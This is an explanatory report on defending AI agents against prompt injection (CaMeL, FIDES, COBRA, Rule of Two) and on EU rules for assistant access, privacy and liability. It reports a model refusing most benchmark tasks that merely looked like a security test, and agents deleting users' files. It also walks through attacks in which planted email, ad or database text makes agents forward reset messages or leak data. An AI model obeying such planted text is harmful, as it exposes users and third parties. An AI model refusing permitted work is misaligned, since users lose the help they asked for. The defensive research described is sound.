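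In June 2025, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advised users not to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The Frontier Model Forum later took up the term "lethal trifecta". In Willison's example, an attacker emails the agent to say that its owner wants password-reset messages forwarded to the attacker and then deleted. An agent that manages a mailbox has all three properties because the reset messages are private, anyone can email it and it can send replies.

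Taking away any one of the three stops the theft, but the ability to send data out is hard to remove completely. An agent that can display an image from the web can put stolen text into the image's address, and loading the image sends the text out. Willison listed more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT and Slack, in which researchers had found attacks of this kind. The makers mostly fixed them by blocking the way the data was sent out.

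But a maker can fix only its own product. People who connect tools from different suppliers can create the dangerous combination themselves, and sometimes a single tool is enough. One connector for GitHub, where programmers store code, could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

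- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

Property C is broader than its counterpart in the trifecta, so the rule also covers an attack that deletes a mailbox without copying it. If an agent needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does.

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant that reads new messages, searches old ones and sends replies. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, which keeps out text planted in spam. But the user would then get no help with messages from strangers, and a friend could still forward a harmful message. The assistant could work without access to the real mailbox, but that is only useful for testing. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after the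 user approves the draft. This last option keeps the assistant most useful, but the user has to keep reading drafts.

Applying the rule to a range of errands shows which ones need all three properties.

| Task | Untrusted text | Private data | Sends or changes something | Easiest way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up train times | Yes | No | Yes, it sends web requests | Already complies |
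| Summarise the inbox | Yes | Yes | No | Already complies if summaries cannot load images or contain links |
| Email receipts to an accountant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fix the recipient in advance |
| Book a concert and tell two friends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fix the two recipients and approve the payment |
| Answer the overnight emails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve every reply |
| Arrange Green's dinner for six | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve every message and web search |

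The rule restricts an agent only a little when the user knows in advance who should receive what, but much more on open-ended jobs, which are the ones companies advertise. Meta admits that the rule suits some popular uses poorly, such as an agent that works in the background while its user is busy. Meta also says that the rule doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes, and that users may approve a request blindly.

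An agent can change capabilities during a session if the change cannot be reversed. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

### One model to plan, another to read

A system can have all three properties without giving them all to the same model. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The reading model sees the text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

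If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the planner tells the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email as $VAR1. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1. The reader writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2. Finally, the planner tells the controller to display $VAR2. The planner sees only the names of the email and the summary, not their text, so an instruction in the email can distort the summary but cannot start an action.

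The reader may pass an answer directly to the planner if the answer comes from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice". An attacker can cause a wrong answer but cannot use it to pass a new instruction to the planner.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner ruins the protection. A hijacked reader can also write a summary that persuades the user to paste private data into a website. Researchers later found that the system is also vulnerable when it acts on something the reader has extracted.

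### Sending Bob his document

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) addressed that weakness with a system called CaMeL, which they introduced in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Send Bob the document he asked for in his last email." In that email, Bob asked for the March budget and, below his request, forwarded a supplier's newsletter without noticing that it contained hidden text. The hidden text includes an instruction for the agent to forward the user's latest password-reset message to an outside address, a false new address for Bob, and a false statement that the document he wants is the salary list.

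An ordinary agent reads all of this together with the user's request, so it may follow any part of the hidden text.

In CaMeL, the planner sees only the user's sentence and writes a short program, in a restricted version of the programming language Python. In simplified form, the program might look like this:

```
email    = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
title    = ask_reader("Which document does Bob want?", email)
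address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", email)
document = find_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A separate program, the interpreter, runs these lines in order and calls the reading model where needed. No line forwards a password-reset message, and the email cannot add a line that does, so that part of the attack fails however persuasive its text is.

The reader may still return the false address as Bob's, and in Willison's 2023 design the document would then go to the attacker. CaMeL prevents this by attaching labels, which its creators call capabilities, to values. The labels record where a value came from and who may read it. Because the address came from the untrusted email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, which might require that the recipient be someone the user already trusts. The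 attacker's address fails this check, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

The false title, which also came from the email, is harder to stop because a policy that checks only recipients would let the salary list go to the real Bob. A stricter policy could check whether Bob is allowed to read that file. If he is allowed to read both the salary list and the file he wanted, this check would not catch the substitution.

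| Planted text | Ordinary agent | Two models, no labels | CaMeL with a policy on recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward a password-reset message | May obey | Cannot obey | Cannot obey |
| Bob has a new address | May send the document there | May send the document there | Blocks the message or asks the user |
| Bob wants the salary list | May send it to Bob | May send it to Bob | May send it to Bob unless another policy forbids this |

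The attacker can also make the job fail, or hope that the user approves the false address because it looks plausible. A better program would take Bob's address from the user's contacts, so the false address would have no effect.

CaMeL can also improve privacy. Reading is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the user's own computer could do the reading. The company that runs the planner would then receive the user's request but not Bob's email. This would address part of Signal's complaint about the company that runs the agent.

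The design protects less against an agent's own mistakes. A user could inspect the program before it runs, but Craig, whose agent deleted his working files, would have seen no harm in a line that clears out an old test copy.

### Tasks completed under CaMeL

Early results showed a large loss of usefulness. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes office work, banking and travel. An undefended agent based on GPT-4o completed 83.0% of ordinary tasks, and 57.7% of attacks on it succeeded. In its published results, CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks and no attacks succeeded, though Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce these results. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

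Newer models perform better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran each under CaMeL. The test used no policies, so it measures only the benefit of fixing the plan in advance.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
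|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Fable 5's completion rates cover only 45 of the 97 tasks. The model refused the rest, perhaps because they looked like part of a security test. With the refusals included, its rate fell from 69.1% to 53.6%. Strong models can also lose a lot of performance. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance, GPT-5.5's score fell from 87.5% to 82.1%, but Fable 5's fell from 88.4% to 67.0%.

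The models in the table whose task completion rates fell least with CaMeL also seemed to need it least. GPT-5.5's rate fell by 13 percentage points, although the attacks were already failing without CaMeL. That is a poor trade for someone who faces only common attacks. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, and a stronger attacker might do better, as one did against Claude Opus 5. Anyone who expects a patient attacker has more reason to accept the loss.

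Most of the failures happened because the planner committed to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds the chosen evening taken can look for another, but under CaMeL the agent can do this only if the planner thought of it beforehand. Some programs also continued with the wrong data, for example when a helper agent could not find the requested dates and returned nearby ones.

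Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simple filter, a model that removes suspicious instructions from everything a tool returns. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 74.1% of AgentDojo's tasks and no attack succeeded. But 16.3% of attacks succeeded on another benchmark, and the researchers concluded that such benchmarks use weak attacks. An attacker may get a message past a filter by rewording it, but rewording doesn't help against CaMeL's fixed program, because the planner never reads the message.

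### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which means labelling data by source and sensitivity and enforcing rules on where it may go. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

FIDES labels data for integrity (whether it comes from a trusted source) and for confidentiality (who may read it). When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets a label at least as strict as either original label. Text based on two files may go only to people who are allowed to read both. For example, if Ann and Bob may read one report, and Bob and Carla another, a summary of both may go only to Bob.

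Labels could stop the theft in OpenAI's example of the overnight emails. One label would allow only the user, and perhaps the accountant, to read the bank statement, and another would show that the request came from a stranger. Either label could be enough to block the message.

Strict labels can soon leave the planner able to do very little, because once it has read one stranger's email, anything it decides afterwards may be labelled untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planner until the text is needed. A separate model can then read the text and extract an answer in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no.

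With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but with the policies turned off, some attacks worked. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. With the policies turned off, however, it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent, because hiding the data made the work more complicated.

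Costa and colleagues also explain why some tasks resist this approach. Sending Bob a document takes the same steps whatever his email contains, but an agent asked to complete today's tasks in a to-do app can't know what to do until it reads the list. It has to treat the text on the list as instructions, so an attacker could add malicious ones if other people can edit the list.

Later systems apply the idea in different ways. Agent-Sentry, described in the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced the details of a sensitive action. SecureClaw (Ma and Schmid, 2026) gives the model a reference number and a short summary in place of a private document. A separate program retrieves and sends the document only if the request exactly matches one that the system has approved. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient after approval, the program does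 not send the message. In a test with GPT-4o mini, SecureClaw reduced successful attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%, but completed tasks also fell from 70.1% to 60.8%.

All of these systems depend on the labels staying attached. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that agents working together can lose them. In one example, where each agent was running CaMeL, a user asked the agents to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the database, where the researchers had planted an instruction, and a coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as the user's own words, so it messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. When the researchers made agents pass untrusted text separately from instructions, no attacks succeeded in their benchmark, but GPT-5.5's completion rate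 fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%.

CaMeL's interpreter can also miss indirect influence. Suppose a program sets a variable to "urgent" if an email mentions a deadline. The planner wrote that word, so the interpreter may label it as trusted, even though a stranger's email determined whether the program used it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version has the same gap.

### Agents that work from screenshots

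CaMeL works best when tools have clear meanings. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but an agent that operates a screen clicks at coordinates. The same click might close a pop-up or confirm a payment. Such an agent also normally looks at the screen before choosing each step, which CaMeL's planner cannot do.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a plan with branches for what the screen might show, such as closing a cookie notice if one is visible. A reading model identifies what is on the screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo's tasks.

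The researchers tested this design on 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection. The protected agent completed 28% of them with one attempt and 57% with five. The higher figure is generous, because someone would have to pick out the successful attempt, and a user cannot take back an email sent during a failed one. The design used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step, used nearly 30 times as many.

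An attacker who cannot add steps to the plan can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their demonstration, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The agent followed its routine for closing such notices, clicked and landed on the attacker's website. The researchers tried to catch such attacks by checking the screen against the page's underlying code and by asking a second model, but some got past both.

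In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) responded with COBRA, a system that limits what the agent may do in each branch. It checks the request that the computer sends to a website, which is easier to interpret than a click. Branch steering succeeded in 90.5% of 74 attack set-ups against an ordinary agent and in 87.8% against the earlier design. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in a larger set. The researchers built these tests around this one weakness, so the 87.8% is not a general failure rate for the earlier design.

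Agents complete fewer tasks under COBRA, most clearly when the same model is tested with and without it. Given up to five attempts, Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 desktop tasks on its own and 38.8% under COBRA.

The protection also depends on COBRA having a description of a website's operations. Without one, it can only allow or block the whole site. In one test, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded without descriptions, and none succeeded with them. Few tools can supply these descriptions reliably. The researchers' own software produced complete ones for 18 of 25 web tasks, and the researchers are unsure whether site owners will publish any. COBRA also doesn't check email that a desktop program sends directly, or changes that programs make to local files.

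### Who writes the rules

A policy is useful only if it is well written, and that is harder for an agent than for a phone app. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an app's maker knows what the app is for and can choose its permissions once, whereas an agent gets a new task with every request. If a user asks it to comment on one issue on GitLab, it should be able only to open that issue and write a comment. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the rules have to change after the agent has read strangers' comments. Starting again with a clean context is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

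The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain policies. This worries Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades and still finds such rules hard to think through. He hopes developers will supply well-chosen defaults. A mail program might allow messages to existing contacts and ask the user before sending to anyone else, which would cover the case of Bob's document without the user having to write a policy.

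The planner can also write the rules, since it sees only trusted information. Zingrillo and colleagues compared COBRA's rules with ones they had written by hand, and COBRA's were right in 28 of 30 cases. Of the other two, one blocked something the user had allowed, and one permitted something the user had not. The result is promising, but the errors weaken the claim to a guarantee, because the system enforces incorrect rules just as strictly.

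### How often the user has to decide

With labels, the system should ask the user fewer questions than under the Rule of Two, because it needs to ask only when untrusted data affects a sensitive action. An agent replying to an existing contact might not need to ask. Someone who writes to new customers all day would still see many approval requests and might accept them by habit. The CaMeL paper lists this kind of user fatigue among the system's limitations.

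In a small test, COBRA asked for missing information in 20 of 22 incomplete requests and asked no unnecessary questions in 11 complete ones. In 11 tasks without an attack, it completed ten when the user typed in the missing detail, such as a delivery address. It completed none when the user told it to use the address already on file, because it stopped before acting on a record it could not trust. This kept the user safe but left them to look up the address, a task people use agents to avoid.

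### Whether products use these designs

No major developer appears to have built a general personal agent around CaMeL or a similar design. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw and the three alternatives they tested in 2026 all put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. Some suppliers promote the dual-model design to businesses. Chi recommends it to corporate buyers in *The dual-LLM pattern in 200 words*, but such marketing is weak evidence of how many companies use it.

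Anthropic has come to rely more on models' judgement. Willison noted in 2026 that it had made auto mode the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. In this mode, a model decides which actions to stop. Parts of the safer designs have reached users in simpler forms. For example, OpenAI's logged-out mode removes one element of the trifecta by keeping the agent out of the user's accounts.

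The limited adoption fits the view of researchers who catalogued safer designs in 2025. In a passage quoted on Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, they write that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend agents that deliberately do less. A company that processes invoices can accept this limit fairly easily, because the steps rarely change and a specialist can write the rules once. The limit is much harder to accept in a personal assistant, which people want mainly for errands nobody has planned.

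## Who should decide what agents may reach

A general assistant needs wide access to be useful, but no current design can guarantee that it will use that access safely. Someone therefore has to decide which assistants get that access and which apps they may open. Apple and Google are obvious candidates because their operating systems already enforce every other permission on a phone. But both also offer their own assistants, which gain an advantage from each limit Apple and Google place on other companies' agents.

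Safety and competition can conflict. If Google lets every assistant read the screen, a scammer's assistant can read it too. If only Gemini may read it, people who would prefer a more private assistant can't get one as useful. The European Union has had to take a position because its competition law for the largest digital platforms, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), requires these "gatekeepers" to give other companies the same access to an operating system's features that their own services have.

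### The order to open Android

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, told Google how to apply that rule to AI assistants. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Android reserves many important functions almost exclusively for Gemini, including taking actions in other apps. The decision covers 11 features, which Google must offer free of charge, including on Android phones from other manufacturers.

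| Feature | What it lets an assistant do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Home button | Open when the user holds the button down | No |
| Wake word | Start when the user says its name | No |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, based on the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
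| Central access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and choose to share | Yes |
| Structured integration | Carry out tasks that apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a background window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings, such as turning off Bluetooth | Yes |
| Existing on-device models | Use models that are already on the phone | No |
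| New on-device models | Install and run its own models | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Users choose which assistants get access to each feature. For the five features that allow certification, Google may also reject assistants that do not meet privacy and security standards, provided the standards are objective and the same for everyone. Google must publish draft standards by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May. Google or an independent body then has four weeks to assess each application.

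Users will start to benefit "as of July 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The Commission's questions and answers give 1 August 2027 as the latest date. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The decision is binding but carries no fine. A company that breaks the DMA can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*.

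An assistant with most of these features would have all three parts of the lethal trifecta, but Gemini already has them today. The order therefore doesn't create a new kind of risk on Android phones. It increases the number of companies whose mistakes or dishonesty could expose users, and certification is supposed to keep that number small.

### Google's security objections

In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), two of Android's security leaders, argue that the order undermines Android's security model. They object first that Google must make ambient data available to any app without requiring certification, which could give malware continuous access to the microphone and screen. The Commission answers that other companies get this data under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google. Those conditions are a weaker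 safeguard than certification, since a scammer can talk someone into consenting. But Google could still require a visible indicator whenever an assistant listens, as long as Gemini displayed it too.

They also say that Google must let users bypass certification and grant features such as screen automation to any app, which they describe as a gift to scammers. This is probably their strongest point, given how people answer permission requests. But Android users can already give an uncertified app the accessibility permission, so the bypass adds less danger than it would if that permission didn't exist, though an agent working in a background window may be harder to notice.

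Their third objection is that outside certifiers could approve assistants without any oversight by Google. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the order, however, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certifications and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm to users. If this reading is right, Google already has much of the authority its engineers want.

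Twelve outside experts signed the engineers' post. Several work for companies that test and certify products, and one is from NCC Group, which had reviewed Private AI Compute for Google. They know the subject well, but some of their employers could gain from stricter certification.

The larger concern in the legal analysis is that Google has kept too much control. The five features that allow certification are the ones a competing assistant needs most, and some of the criteria are vague, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Claude Fable 5.1's results in the coding tests depended heavily on how strong the attacker was, so whoever chooses the test can largely decide who passes. Most of Google's regular progress reports to the Commission will become public only if the Commission asks for a publishable version, which will make it harder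 for competitors to spot unfair treatment.

In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission wrote that a gatekeeper must not have discretion over who benefits from the DMA. The legal analysis suggests that the Commission now considers agents riskier than the headphones and watches at issue in that case. This distinction is sensible because an agent, unlike a pair of headphones, can read an email and act on it.

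Google appealed in September. Oliver Bethell, its senior director for competition, said the decision would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. The case is before the EU's General Court, as Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports. An appeal does not suspend an EU decision unless the court orders it, so Google has to keep preparing to comply.

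### Siri AI and the European iPhone

Apple responded to the same rule by withholding its new assistant. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that launching Siri AI on European iPhones and iPads would require it to give any AI system nearly unlimited access to the device. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants would reach the features that Siri AI uses. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months.

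The Commission refused. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He compared the request to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit.

Apple's intermediary could be a good design because it resembles a reference monitor. Apple did not say in its announcement whether Siri AI would also have to go through it. That requirement would give Apple a strong reason to make the intermediary both safe and convenient. Otherwise, other assistants might get slower or narrower access to the same data than Siri AI.

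Apple can fairly point out that Google has more than a year to comply while Gemini keeps its access. The Commission says Google has had to obey the DMA since March 2024 and that the order only explains how. That may be legally sound, but Gemini keeps a head start that the Commission would not allow Siri AI.

Apple's safety argument is also harder to reconcile with what it allows on the Mac. Siri AI is available on Macs in the EU, where the DMA's access rule does not cover macOS, and other companies' agents can read messages on a Mac if the user allows it. The dispute over Muse shows why Apple is uncomfortable with that arrangement. In December, Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said the company still wanted to bring Siri AI to everyone while preserving privacy and security, according to trend.at's *KI-Siri* (2026). Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones and iPads at the time.

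### Platform owners as judges of their competitors

A platform owner can enforce a limit on every app at once. In 2012, after users discovered that the social app Path was uploading their address books, Apple made all iPhone apps ask before they could read contacts. A regulator could have punished Path but could not have changed every iPhone with a software update. Such limits also protect the inexperienced users Gruber worries about.

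Heer worries about a company setting limits on agents that compete with its own. On a Mac, Siri can use an app's data unless the user excludes the app, while another company's agent has to ask for access. He expects Apple to exempt Siri from any stricter access requests too. Even an agent that a user trusted more than Siri would then struggle to compete, whatever its abilities.

Heer doesn't think Apple is tightening access to protect Siri, but a rule can favour Siri even if Apple's motives are good. He also thinks Siri was poor for a decade partly because it lacked competition. If so, restricting access leaves users with a worse assistant.

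Apple may be justified in giving some assistants deeper access than others. It processes Siri's harder requests on servers whose software outsiders can check, and many competitors can't offer that. Apple could require such servers for deep access and let any company that built them qualify. A condition based on who made the assistant would be much harder to defend on safety grounds.

### Letting an app close itself to agents

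Signal would give more of the decision to app makers, who know what data their apps hold and what could go wrong if it leaked. A clinic's app may hold test results that a patient has not yet seen, and a messaging app holds messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them. An operating system cannot easily tell which screens show sensitive data like this.

Most of the controls developers have today were built for other purposes. On Windows, Signal uses a setting meant to stop people copying films, which makes screenshots of its window come out blank. macOS has a similar setting, but developers report that newer capture tools can ignore it. Android apps can block screenshots and recordings by marking a screen as secure, but a program with the accessibility permission may still be able to read the text directly.

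Android comes closest to a proper control. Since Android 14, developers have been able to mark parts of an app as sensitive, so that only services declared as accessibility tools can read or operate them. Android's structured integration is also closed by default, so an agent can use only the tasks a developer has chosen to offer. The Commission's order keeps this choice for developers, but its description of screen automation mentions only the user's consent. An agent might therefore still operate a shop's app through the screen, even if the shop offers agents no tasks.

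To close that gap, an app would need to declare its limits once and have the operating system apply them to every route. The app could set separate limits for reading the screen, reading notifications, opening stored files and taking actions. A bank could then let an agent read a balance but not make a payment. The operating system would have to apply the limits to its own assistant too, or they would mainly restrict competing assistants.

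The main drawback of letting app makers decide is that they may close their apps to agents for commercial reasons. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is an early test of who has the final say. In March 2026, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary order against Perplexity's shopping agent. She found that it probably entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. If Amazon's view prevails, a customer's permission will not be enough, even for a harmless task such as comparing prices.

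An app maker's veto over agents is easier to justify when it protects someone else. Blocking agents from a Signal conversation protects the other person in it, whereas blocking them from a page of prices mostly protects the shop. Operating systems could let users override only the second kind of veto, but someone would have to classify the apps, and many contain both kinds of data. For example, a shopping app may include messages from a private seller.

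### People who rely on assistive software

Screen readers use the same routes as many agents, so a control that blocks every program except the app itself would also shut out blind people. Apple makes the iPhone's screen reader and can exempt it. Many blind Windows users rely on independent screen readers such as NVDA and JAWS, so Windows would need a way to recognise them.

Android relies on developers to declare that their service is an accessibility tool, and Google's app store has rules about who may do so. An app from outside the store could make the declaration falsely. Stricter checks would catch more false declarations but could burden small projects, including some assistive tools made by volunteers.

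Agents make the distinction harder to draw because they can be assistive tools themselves. Someone who cannot use their hands might want an agent to read and answer their Signal messages, doing the job of a screen reader and a keyboard. Other people might use the same program for convenience, so a label on the program can't show who needs it. Asking users to prove a disability would be intrusive.

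The user could instead make an exception for one agent in one app. Scammers would try to talk people into making these exceptions, and the other people in the conversation would lose some protection. Allowing them still seems better than leaving disabled people unable to use the app, particularly if each exception covers only one app.

### Users and lawmakers

Users have a strong claim to decide. They know what they want done, the data is largely theirs, and they suffer if the agent fails. They can also weigh things only they know, such as how much an hour saved each day is worth to them. But people often misunderstand the permissions they grant, and they can't consent for their friends. Users therefore make better decisions about a named folder or conversation than about everything on a device.

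Lawmakers can bind Apple, Google and Meta at once, and they don't sell assistants. They can require a company to apply to its own product the same rules that it applies to others, which no competitor or user can do. But they act slowly. The Commission opened its Android case in January 2026 and decided it in less than six months, which is quick for a regulator, but the changes are not due until the summer of 2027. Muse, by contrast, reached millions of downloads within about two months of its launch.

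The DMA is also a competition law, so it mainly opens access. It applies only in the EU and only to designated gatekeepers. It barely regulates what an agent's maker does with the messages it receives, which falls under privacy law.

### What privacy law already requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company whose agent sends messages to its servers. The company needs a legal basis for using the data. It must collect only what the purpose requires, keep the data secure and explain what it does with the data. If the use is likely to create a high risk, the company has to assess that risk beforehand. A separate EU rule generally requires consent before a company reads information stored on someone's device, unless the reading is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested.

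These duties also cover the friend who sent the message. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so a user can generally let an agent sort their own messages without breaking it. The exemption does not cover the company that provides the agent. In Green's example of a dinner for six, a guest's allergy is health data, which is subject to stricter rules. Explicit consent is the most obvious way to meet them, but only the guest can give it, and the company has no contact with the guest.

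The UK's data protection regulator, which enforces a law very similar to the GDPR, wrote in a January 2026 report on agents that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or use. The risks it listed include purposes so broad that they allow almost any use of data, access to more data than a task needs, and the concentration of personal information in assistants. It also warned that when several companies are behind an agent, it can be hard to tell which is responsible for what. These concerns are close to Signal's, but the regulator treats them as problems for companies to solve rather than reasons to keep agents out.

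The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as when a company promises that its agent reads messages only on request but the agent also reads them at other times. California's privacy law goes further and counts the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient, which an agent's maker usually isn't. Since January 2026, regulations have required businesses covered by the law to assess the risks before they start processing such data.

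California and several other states require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before an outsider intercepts it. It is unclear whether an agent that reads a message after delivery has intercepted it. A company that relies on one person's consent therefore takes some legal risk in those states, besides the risk it creates for the other people in the conversation.

### Who pays for a loss

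Developers' terms tend to hold users responsible for losses, as Anthropic's guidance for its Chrome extension does. The law overrides such terms in some cases, depending on the kind of loss.

A user's liability for an agent's purchase depends mainly on whether the user authorised it. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but a charge counts as unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. If a user gives an agent a card and it buys a ticket for the wrong Friday, the user will probably have to pay. Most states also recognise contracts that software makes without a person reviewing them. The law is still unsettled on purchases made by an agent that planted text has hijacked. The user could argue that the attacker made the purchase, and the bank could reply that the user had given the agent the card.

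Deleted files come under different rules, set by a revised EU directive on product liability that treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim for destroyed data without proving that the developer was careless, but they must show that the product was defective. Courts may presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms.

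The directive covers data only if people do not use it for professional purposes. If Baude had lived in Europe and failed to recover his files, he probably could not have claimed compensation for his lecture notes, though a family could claim for its photos. The directive also exempts free, open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity, so people who use a volunteer project's agent may have nobody to claim from.

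Leaked messages do not by themselves count as damage under the directive. Under the GDPR, however, both the user and the friend can seek compensation, including for distress, if a company harmed them by breaking the rules. A successful attack does not necessarily mean the company broke the rules, but the company has to prove its security was appropriate. In the United States, claimants generally have to show concrete harm to sue in federal court, which is difficult when nobody knows who has seen the messages.

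The EU proposed making fault-based claims over AI easier, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. When users bear the loss, developers have less financial reason to narrow an agent's access. Banks that have to refund customers for card fraud, by contrast, have a reason to pay for systems that detect it.
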